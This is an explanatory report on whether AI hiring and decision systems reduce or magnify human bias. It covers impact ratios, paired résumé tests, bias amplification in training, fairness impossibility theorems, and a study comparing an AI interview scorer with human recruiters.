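# Bias in AI decision systems: whether AI reduces or magnifies human bias, and what explanation tools can find

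## What bias means in a decision system and how it is measured

An AI decision system is software that learns from data to score, rank, accept or reject people, or to advise someone who does. Employers use them to screen job applicants, score interviews and grade the work of call-centre staff. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

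Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, such as men and women or Black and White applicants. Supporters of hiring software expect it to be fairer than a recruiter because it applies one rule to every applicant and does not get tired. Critics expect software trained on recruiters' past choices to repeat those choices on a larger scale, with less chance that anyone will notice. Researchers can test both expectations, but they measure bias in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

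### From examples to a decision

A typical system has a set of examples, a model trained on them, a score, a threshold, and a person or program that acts on the result. The hiring vendor pymetrics is a convenient case. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics built to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. Software turns their play into a long list of numbers. To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics collects the same measurements from at least 50 people who already hold that job and marks them as positive examples. It marks random profiles from its database as negative examples. These marks are the labels, the recorded answers that the model learns to predict. Training adjusts the model until its output separates positive from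 negative examples as well as it can.

The trained model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. The output is "recommend" if the score is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. The employer decides whom to interview. About 42% of applications to an average position score below 0.5. Because a position draws about 2,400 applications on average, Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. Some employers prefer three colour bands or five tiers to a yes or no, so different employers can treat the same score differently.

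The label in this case records whether the client picked someone as an example employee, not whether that person is good at the job, although clients presumably pick people they are pleased with. This choice is the main way a client influences the model, and any skew in it affects every score that follows.

### Three meanings of bias

A person who calls a decision system biased may mean that it has an outcome gap, accepting a larger share of one group than of another. They may mean that it depends on a group cue, so that a decision changes when only a name or some other sign of group membership changes. Or they may mean unequal error, where the system wrongly rejects a larger share of one group among people who would do the job well, or wrongly accepts a larger share of one group among people who would do it badly.

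An invented example shows how far these can differ. Two hundred people apply for a data-entry job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty applicants from group A and 40 from group B would do the job well, perhaps because more of group A went to schools that taught typing. In both groups, a program that receives only the result of a typing test accepts 90% of the capable applicants and 15% of the others. It therefore accepts 54 + 6 = 60 people from group A and 36 + 9 = 45 from group B.

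The employer dislikes the gap and switches to a program that also receives each applicant's group and applies a separate threshold to each group, so that 50 people pass from each. It accepts 48 capable applicants and 2 others from group A, and 38 capable applicants and 12 others from group B.

| | Typing test only | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from group A | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
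| Accepted from group B | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Does changing the stated group change any decision? | No | Yes |
| Capable applicants rejected, group A | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Capable applicants rejected, group B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The typing-test program has an outcome gap, but it doesn't depend on a stated group and its error rates are equal. The program with separate thresholds has no outcome gap, but it depends on the group cue and its error rates are unequal. Someone could call either program fair or unfair depending on the measure they use, and some measures of fairness conflict mathematically. Leaving the group out of the input doesn't settle where a gap came from, because a typing score can act as a proxy, which is an input that carries information about group membership without naming it.

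US employment law has separate names for the two kinds of bias that are easier to observe. Disparate treatment means that a decision depends on group membership, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice produces a gap in outcomes between groups. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, illustrates the difference with two suits brought in 2019 by the federal enforcement agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). One alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women. The other concerned a retail chain whose employees had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

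Unequal error is harder to establish, because an employer seldom learns how the people it turned away would have performed. It is easier to study when someone can check the system's answer afterwards, for example when a supervisor listens to a call that software has graded.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard measure of outcome gaps compares groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a system accepts or recommends, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a system accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and group B's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidance, a ratio below 0.8, such as group B's, is low enough to prompt scrutiny.

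Small groups can produce a low ratio by luck. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, therefore find adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is also statistically significant. Their test divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the two groups' combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the invented case, p is 0.525 and z is about 2.12, so there is a finding of adverse impact. If only 20 people had applied from each group and the program had accepted 12 and 9, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be about 0.95 and there would be no finding of adverse impact.

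The ratio can mislead on its own, so the selection rates should always accompany it. A system that accepts 95 of 100 people from one group and 77 of 100 from another passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects the second group more than four times as often. A system that accepts 2 in 100 and 1 in 100 fails with a ratio of 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and an average over many jobs can hide a large gap in one of them.

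The rule's legal standing is now in dispute. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines build on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, because both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and neither was significantly related to job performance. Under this doctrine, an outcome gap alone has never been unlawful, since an employer can defend a practice as job-related.

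In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, an outcome gap matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that liability for the gap pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The program with separate thresholds is an extreme version of what the office objects to.

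The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, as the employer association CWC points out in *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*. The guidelines were still in effect when the office issued the opinion. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, the impact ratio can still be used as a measurement, and most of the research on hiring software that reports outcome gaps reports them as impact ratios.

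### Paired tests

A gap in outcomes between two groups of applicants is not enough to establish its cause, because the groups may also differ in experience, schooling or many other things. A researcher usually sees less of this information than the employer did. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) starts from this problem. Earlier researchers had tried to solve it by training pairs of actors, one from each group, and sending them to the same job interviews. But no two actors are alike in everything an employer might care about, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected how they behaved.

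Paper applications avoid both difficulties. In a paired test, researchers show a decision-maker two versions of a case that differ only in a group cue, such as the name at the top of a résumé. They can submit the same document to software twice, changing only the cue. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so researchers send recruiters different but comparable résumés and assign the names at random. Differences between the documents then average out over many applications.

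When both versions in a pair succeed or both fail, the pair adds the same amount to each group's total, so the difference between the groups doesn't change. Only discordant pairs, whose two versions receive different decisions, change it. If b is the number of pairs in which only the version with the favoured group's name succeeds, and c is the number in which only the other version does, the gap in selection rates over N pairs is exactly (b − c) / N. For example, if 1,000 pairs yield b = 20 and c = 10, the gap is one percentage point, regardless of how many of the other 970 pairs succeeded.

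To find out whether 20 against 10 is more than luck, suppose the name makes no systematic difference. Each discordant pair is then as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The difference b − c is a sum of b + c steps of plus or minus one, so it has an average of zero and a variance of b + c. The squared difference divided by that variance is the core of McNemar's statistic. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who apply paired tests to language models, use it in the usual form, with a small correction because counts are whole numbers:

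χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. For counts of 20 and 10, the statistic is 9² / 30 = 2.7, which is too small to rule out chance. With ten times as many pairs and the same one-point gap, the counts are 200 and 100, and the statistic is 99² / 300, or about 32.7, which chance is very unlikely to produce.

McNemar's test detects whether changing the cue shifts decisions more often in one direction than the other, so it can miss a program's dependence on the cue. Suppose a program always gives the same answer to the same input, and 100 pairs are discordant, 50 in each direction. The statistic is close to zero, even though changing the name changed 100 decisions. The counts b and c are therefore useful alongside the gap.

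The result also depends on which cases are tested. If every résumé scores far above or far below the threshold, changing the name can shift every score without producing a discordant pair. Finding no discordant pairs among such clear-cut cases is therefore weak evidence that names have no effect.

### The human baseline

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four fictitious résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker. They gave one stronger and one weaker résumé names that were common among African-Americans and rare among White people, according to Massachusetts birth records, and gave the other two distinctively White names. They then measured whether the employer called or wrote back about an interview.

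Among 2,435 résumés in each group, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%. The gap was 3.20 percentage points, so the White rate was about 50% higher. The estimated benefit of a White name equaled that of eight additional years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the White callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%, but the African-American rate only from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase that could be due to chance.

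Their results also provide a real example of McNemar's statistic, with advertisements in place of pairs. Employers treated the two groups equally for 1,166 of the 1,323 advertisements, including 1,103 for which they called nobody. White applicants received more callbacks for 111 advertisements and African-American applicants for 46. The statistic is (65 − 1)² / 157, or about 26.1, far above 3.84. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that the design measures callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that it covers only people with racially distinctive names, and that newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work.

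In a much larger experiment published in 2022, Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies, most of them in the Fortune 500. They aimed to cover up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send four pairs of applications for each job. Each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

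Later papers sometimes report these figures differently. Gao and colleagues, for instance, give the gap from the larger experiment as 1.6 points, while the published article gives 2.1. The gaps in the two experiments are fairly close in percentage points, at 3.2 and 2.1, but very different in proportion, at 50% and 9%, largely because employers in the later study contacted nearly three times as many applicants overall. The impact ratios are about 0.67 and 0.92. The average large company in the later study would therefore pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, even though the random assignment of names leaves little doubt that race affected who heard back.

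Employers also differ widely from the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, while limiting the expected share of false identifications to 5%. Companies that called applicants back from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps. The average gender gap was not significant, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

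These results may not be a purely human baseline, since large employers may already have used software somewhere in the process. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, which makes screening algorithms an unlikely source of the differences between companies. Their figures reflect whatever mix of people and tools each employer used.

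### "Less biased than people" and "unbiased"

A vendor may claim that its software is less biased than people or that it is unbiased, and sales material can easily switch between the two claims. Showing that software is less biased than people requires measuring human decisions on the same cases and by the same measure, preferably decisions made by the recruiters whom the software would replace. A program with a one-point gap between Black and White names would do better than the average company in the experiment by Kline and colleagues and worse than some of the companies in it, but it would still be biased.

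The claim that software is unbiased concerns only the software, so researchers can test it without comparing the software with a recruiter. The test does need enough cases. If 1,000 pairs produce ten discordant pairs in each direction, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap nearly half the size of the one at large US employers could go undetected. The result would also apply only to the cue the researchers varied and the kind of bias they measured. The typing-test program passes any test that swaps names because it never receives names, yet its impact ratio is 0.75. Whether it would improve on a recruiter depends on what the recruiter would have done with the same 200 applications.

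## How bias enters a model, and when training enlarges or reduces it

A hiring model is trained on an employer's records, so much of its bias comes from those records. Bias can enter in several ways, and the trained model may be more biased than the people who made the records or, under some conditions, less biased.

### Routes from the records to the model

Bias enters a model most directly through biased labels. If recruiters rejected women because of their sex, the label "was hired" reflects a preference for men as well as the other reasons for each decision, so a model that predicts the label well has to reproduce that preference.

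Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual historical example. Reuters reported in 2018 that an Amazon team had started work in 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not disadvantage women in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the project, and Amazon never published the model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

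Removing a few words from a résumé could not remove the bias, because many other details act as proxies for group membership. A home address, for example, can stand in for ethnicity (*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, 2025). *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the wording of occupational biographies carried information about gender, and that software had an adverse impact even though it never received data on group membership. Training puts weight on a proxy only if it helps to predict the label, so proxies usually cause harm in combination with another fault in the data. If recruiters avoided applicants from one ethnic group, and that group lives mostly in two postcodes, those postcodes predict rejection and the model will use them.

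An unrepresentative sample can harm a group even if every label is right, because ordinary training minimises the average error and a small group contributes little to that average. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training examples come from group A and 50 from group B. A change to the model that corrects 19 mistakes in group A and causes 15 new ones in group B reduces the total number of mistakes, so training favours it. The error rate falls by 2 percentage points in group A and rises by 30 in group B. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes this problem in software that grades the work of students who are learning English.

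Recruiters' preferences can still affect a model trained on job performance instead of hiring decisions, because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The employer can find its mistaken hires in the records, but not its mistaken rejections. The missing data can make a group look stronger or weaker than it is. If recruiters held group B to a higher standard, the few people they hired from it will perform unusually well, and the group will look stronger than it is. If they never hired anyone from group B without a degree, the model has to extrapolate from other people to score such applicants.

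Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, argue that standard hiring algorithms make this worse because their design leads them to select only from groups with a proven record. Their own résumé-screening algorithm also gives applicants credit when their quality is uncertain, so an employer using it will interview some people from under-represented groups partly to find out how good they are.

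A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs well.

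The same fault affects COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The data record whether police arrested the person again. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests overstates Black defendants' risk of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested.

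### When training enlarges a gap

A model can produce a larger difference between groups than the one in its training data, an effect called bias amplification. Suppose every past vacancy for a role had two finalists, a man and a woman, that the man got the job 70% of the time, and that the records contain almost nothing else that predicts the choice. A model that always picks the man matches the records for 70% of the vacancies. A model that picks the man at random 70% of the time would match them for only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours the first model, and a 70:30 split in the records becomes 100:0 in the decisions.

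Better inputs can reverse the effect. For example, the model might also use a work sample that points to the person who got the job with probability s, whether that person was a man or a woman. When it points to the woman, the odds that she got the job are 0.3s to 0.7(1 − s), so the model picks her only if s is above 0.7. A work sample that is right 65% of the time therefore doesn't change the decisions. One that is right 80% of the time points to the woman in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of vacancies, and the model picks her each time. The men's share is then 62%, down from 70% in the records.

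*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that, for a family of simple models, even the best possible predictor can amplify bias if its inputs are less informative about the correct answer than the overall frequency of each answer. Any change that removes this amplification makes the predictor less accurate. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives conditions under which training enlarges or reduces a gap, and supports them with experiments.

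In the vacancies example, the jump to 100% happens when the model turns a probability into a decision. A model that reported a 70% chance for every man would match the records exactly. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable effect in image generators, where changing only the settings that control how a trained model produces pictures could reduce or amplify its bias.

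The best-known measurements of bias amplification come from photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the person performing it, using about 60,000 images of 212 activities. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the model's predictions for new images. For serving, the men's share fell from 40% to 12%. The model amplified the gender imbalance by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender made up at least 70% of the people in the training images. Only about 46% of the activities showed any amplification. In a second set of images, labelled with objects rather than activities, the average was 3.6 points.

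In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that this way of measuring ignores how common each group is and mixes different kinds of amplification, such as guessing a person's gender from the activity and guessing the activity from the person's gender. The second kind matters more for hiring, where the model predicts an outcome for a person whose group it may be able to detect. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the measure in *BRIDGE the Gap* is the gap between the groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labels. Zero means that the model is as biased as its data, and the data may be very biased.

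In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) applied Wang and Russakovsky's measure to models trained on data whose bias they controlled. They took standard image collections, randomly divided the objects into a positive and a negative class, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion is unrelated to what an object is, but the researchers could choose how common it was in each class. The models consistently amplified a partial link between group and class, while with no link there was nothing to amplify.

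How much the models amplified the bias depended on routine engineering choices. Very small and very large models amplified it more than those in between, while medium-sized training sets led to more amplification than very small or very large ones. Amplification was also strongest early in training. Hall and colleagues suspected that this was because a model can recognise that an image is inverted more easily than it can recognise the object, and so relies on inversion first. To test this, they swapped the roles, making inversion the class to predict and the object the group. The models then reduced the bias early in training. In another experiment, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group and varied how visible each was. Models reduced the bias when the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the class.

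Hall and colleagues studied image models with two classes and artificial groups, so their numbers do not carry over to hiring, but the mechanism may well do so. Their models amplified bias most when group membership was easier to recognize than the class. Hiring is similar, because a first name is much easier to read from a résumé than the ability to manage a warehouse.

There is less evidence on decisions about people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai applied causal methods to the COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica, to separate bias in the data from bias that a model adds. They found that race influenced the outcomes in the data, and that common models trained on those data increased that influence.

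Large language models are neural networks trained on text, and they can read a résumé and give a judgment. A developer first trains a base model to continue text from a huge collection, then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models. Each model chose one of two applicants for an interview, in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied the name and graduation year of one applicant. On average, post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 by 3.6 percentage points relative to applicants under 35, and the relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. Changes related to race and gender were smaller and came largely from a few models.

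Post-training also made the models better at picking qualified applicants. The match between an applicant's background and the job explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Bone and colleagues could examine the intermediate steps in only one model family. In that family, the step in which a model learns to imitate example answers brought both the largest improvement in selection and the increase in age bias. A developer who checked only for better selection would have missed that increase.

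### Learning from its own choices

A system can also develop a bias without biased data if it bases each decision on the results of earlier ones, because it then learns only about the options it has tried. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) used a task to study this process in people, who can form stereotypes about groups that do not differ. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a later version of the task to language models.

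The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional town whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is given a vacancy and one applicant from each group, selects an applicant, and is told whether the hire succeeded. The vacancies fall into four classes, represented by jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style.

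The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular classes of job. Their index uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's jobs spread over the four classes. It subtracts each group's entropy from the highest possible value and averages the result over groups and games. The index is 0 if every group gets an even mix and 2 if each group works in only one class. Random hiring gives 0.25, because 40 random hires don't spread perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, ranging from 0.89 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, when it reasoned before answering, to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did.

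The pattern of jobs varied from game to game about as much as it did for people. One game might produce Tufa doctors and another Weki doctors, so the models probably had not learned associations with the invented names from their training text. The outcome gap came from early luck. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, hiring another looks sensible, and the model never gets evidence that a Reku doctor would have done equally well. This doesn't lower the model's expected score, since any strategy earns an average of 36 points out of 40, so a model can play as well as possible and still divide jobs by ancestry.

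Neither asking the models to reason first nor making their answers more random reliably solved the problem. Lowering the chance of success to 10% forced them to try more options and reduced the separation, though not for every model. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job, worked best. It reduced separation to below the level of random hiring in almost every model. Wu and colleagues caution that such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in their success rates, for instance because of education.

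Real recruiters know more than an applicant's ancestry, and they wait months to learn whether a hire worked out. In a variant about placing refugees in cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. The effect is therefore probably weaker when a model screens full résumés, but an employer that retrains a model on the people it selected creates the same kind of loop.

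### Noisy recruiters and consistent models

Supporters of hiring software point out that recruiters are inconsistent as well as biased. Their decisions vary with their mood, the weather and which colleague opens the file. A model that learns from thousands of these decisions can average out the inconsistency. But the inconsistency is also useful, because a recruiter who dislikes some kind of applicant will occasionally interview one anyway, and the results enter the records.

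Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, works out when this is enough to reduce bias. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Candidates of the stronger type pass the interview with probability p₁ and those of the weaker type with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter has a taste for the weaker type, but random shocks sometimes override it, so the stronger candidate gets the interview with probability q, which is at most one half. An engineer then receives records showing each candidate's type and whether they got an offer, but not who had an interview. Among the stronger type, the share with an offer is qp₁, and among the weaker type it is (1 − q)p₀. The model always picks the type with the larger share. It therefore picks the stronger type if

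q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

In an invented example, self-taught programmers pass the interview 60% of the time and graduates of famous universities 30% of the time, but the recruiter prefers the graduates. The threshold is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The table shows 1,000 choices by each of two recruiters who differ only in how consistent they are. The less consistent one picks the self-taught candidate 40% of the time, and the more consistent one 25%.

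| | Less consistent recruiter | More consistent recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught candidates interviewed | 400 | 250 |
| Offers to self-taught candidates | 240 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |
| Offers to famous-university graduates | 180 of 1,000 | 225 of 1,000 |
| The trained model picks | Self-taught, every time | Famous university, every time |
| Interviews passed under the recruiter | 42% | 37.5% |
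| Interviews passed under the model | 60% | 30% |

The first model is less biased than the recruiter who trained it, in the sense that it no longer favors candidates who do worse. The second is more biased, because it gives self-taught candidates no interviews, while the recruiter gave them a quarter. Both models have an extreme outcome gap, and if the two types of candidate were men and women, both models' decisions would depend on gender.

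Cowgill's other results follow from the same inequality. The larger the real difference between the types, the less inconsistent the recruiter has to be for the model to pick correctly. With pass rates of 90% and 10%, the recruiter would only need to pick the stronger type slightly more than 10% of the time. Even when the model picks correctly, some bias remains in its estimates. In the first column, self-taught candidates look 1.33 times as good as the others, when they are twice as good. Only a recruiter who chose at random would produce records with the right ratio. Data from experts may be worse than data from beginners if experts are more consistent in their preferences. A very close fit to past decisions is also a bad sign, because consistent bias produces a close fit.

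The theory depends on assumptions that may not hold. The shocks must be random, so that the disfavoured candidates who get through are typical of their type. The records of success must also be fair. If interviewers' bias discounts each success by a self-taught candidate, the model is less able to correct the recruiter. In the first column, a discount of more than 25% makes the model pick the famous universities. Above 50%, no amount of inconsistency helps. Cowgill also accepts that historical bias about some characteristics, such as race and gender, may be too consistent to correct, even if there is enough noise to correct mistakes about college majors or grades.

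When two groups are equally able (p₀ = p₁), the threshold in the inequality is one half. A biased recruiter is below it by definition, so averaging always makes things worse. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, about 40% of the callbacks went to résumés with African-American names, although the résumés were equivalent. A model that saw only the names, learned from those callbacks and had to choose between one applicant from each group would pick the White name every time, by the same step that turned 70:30 into 100:0.

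A model that learned only from the outcomes of people who were interviewed would avoid much of this. In both columns of the table, 60% of the self-taught candidates who had an interview passed it, compared with 30% of the others, so a model using those rates would make the right choice in either case. Its training data would have to record who had an interview, and the recruiter would have to interview some people of each type for reasons unrelated to their ability, or the problem of selective labels would return. Cowgill also tested a model on real applicants for software jobs. It did better than the recruiters and selected more candidates from unusual backgrounds.

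### Why one score cannot satisfy every measure of fairness

Even an employer that overcomes all these problems and has correct labels for everyone may be unable to treat two groups equally by every measure. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Chouldechova proved a closely related result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

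One reasonable demand is calibration. Among applicants who score 80%, 80% should be capable, whatever their group. Another is that error rates should be the same in both groups. The next table covers the same 100 applicants from group A (60 capable) and 100 from group B (40 capable). A program gives each applicant a score of 80% or 30%, and the employer accepts those who score 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
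|---|---|---|
| Capable, among those scored 80% | 48 of 60 | 16 of 20 |
| Capable, among those scored 30% | 12 of 40 | 24 of 80 |
| Capable applicants rejected | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Other applicants accepted | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a capable applicant from group B is three times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. Conversely, the typing test described earlier has equal error rates in both groups, but 90% of the people it accepts from group A are capable (54 of 60), compared with 80% from group B (36 of 45), so acceptance is weaker evidence of ability in group B.

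A short proof shows that better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is capable, known as its base rate, x the average score of its capable members, and y the average score of the rest. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

px + (1 − p)y = p

Rearranging gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the left side, but the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 1 and y = 0, where the left side is undefined.

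Chouldechova's version concerns decisions instead of average scores. Let v be the share of accepted people who are capable, m the share of capable people whom the system rejects, and f the share of the others whom it accepts. Counting the people in each category gives

f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, f must differ, unless the system makes no mistaken acceptances or accepts nobody who is capable. The difference in f is small when base rates are close or the predictions are very good, and it can be large otherwise.

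The argument over COMPAS was partly about this choice. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been classified as higher risk. Critics replied that comparing error rates was misleading because recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants, and the developer defended the scores by arguing that they predicted equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true of the same program. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that many critics accept that arrest data are biased, and they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. If policing creates some of the difference in base rates, a score can be calibrated to the arrest data and still overstate the risk for Black defendants. The theorem takes the labels as given, so it cannot show whether a difference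 in base rates is real.

The same algebra applies to human decisions. A recruiter who accepted the same 80 people as the program in the table would have the same unequal error rates, and could correct them only by letting acceptance mean something different for each group.

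## Studies that compare AI and human decisions on the same cases

The most direct way to find out whether an employer's model is more or less biased than its recruiters is to have both judge the same applicants, then compare their choices with each other and with what the applicants did later. Few researchers have done this with real vacancies, and they have mostly measured outcome gaps. Only one team also hid applicants' names to test whether decisions depended on a group cue.

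### The same interviews, scored twice

The fullest comparison comes from Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Starting in April 2024, they advertised technology jobs in the United States for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to a recorded interview, in which a person answers five set questions alone, with up to two minutes for each. The interviews ran on a commercial platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time. Of these interviews, 1,019 received scores from both the platform's AI tool and professional recruiters, who used the same criteria.

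The tool transcribes the answers and scores the text for qualities such as communication, adaptability and composure. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model combines those numbers with a record of which words occurred. The vendor trained the tool on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts who met regularly to keep their standards consistent. The tool therefore learned from human judgments, but these were collected more carefully than an ordinary employer's hiring records. It doesn't receive the applicant's voice, face, résumé, or stated gender or race, although the wording of an answer can still act as a proxy for gender or race.

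Four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm watched or listened to the same recordings. They didn't know that a tool was also scoring the interviews, or that they were in an experiment. Their ratings of the 100 interviews that all four scored had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation between the evaluators' scores and the tool's was only 0.43, so the evaluators and the tool often rated different candidates highly.

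The tool and the recruiters also scored demographic groups differently. On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored women 0.11 lower, though the recruiters' gap could be due to chance. The tool scored underrepresented minorities (mainly Black and Hispanic applicants in this study) 0.19 higher on average than everyone else, and the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. The table shows how these differences affect a shortlist.

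| | Women | Underrepresented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| All scored applicants | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37.1% | 30.3% |
| AI tool's top quarter | 51.9% | 37.4% |
| Recruiters' top tenth | 37.1% | 30.0% |
| AI tool's top tenth | 57.8% | 42.0% |

In the top quarter, the AI shortlist had about 15 percentage points more women and 7 points more minority applicants.

But the tool reversed the gap between men and women and made it larger. If each shortlist held a quarter of the applicants, the recruiters would have accepted 22.5% of the women and 26.7% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.84 for women. The tool would have accepted 31.5% of the women and 20.5% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.65 for men, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance (z is about 4). With the three jobs pooled, the recruiters' list passes the four-fifths rule, but the tool's list fails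 it, showing adverse impact on men.

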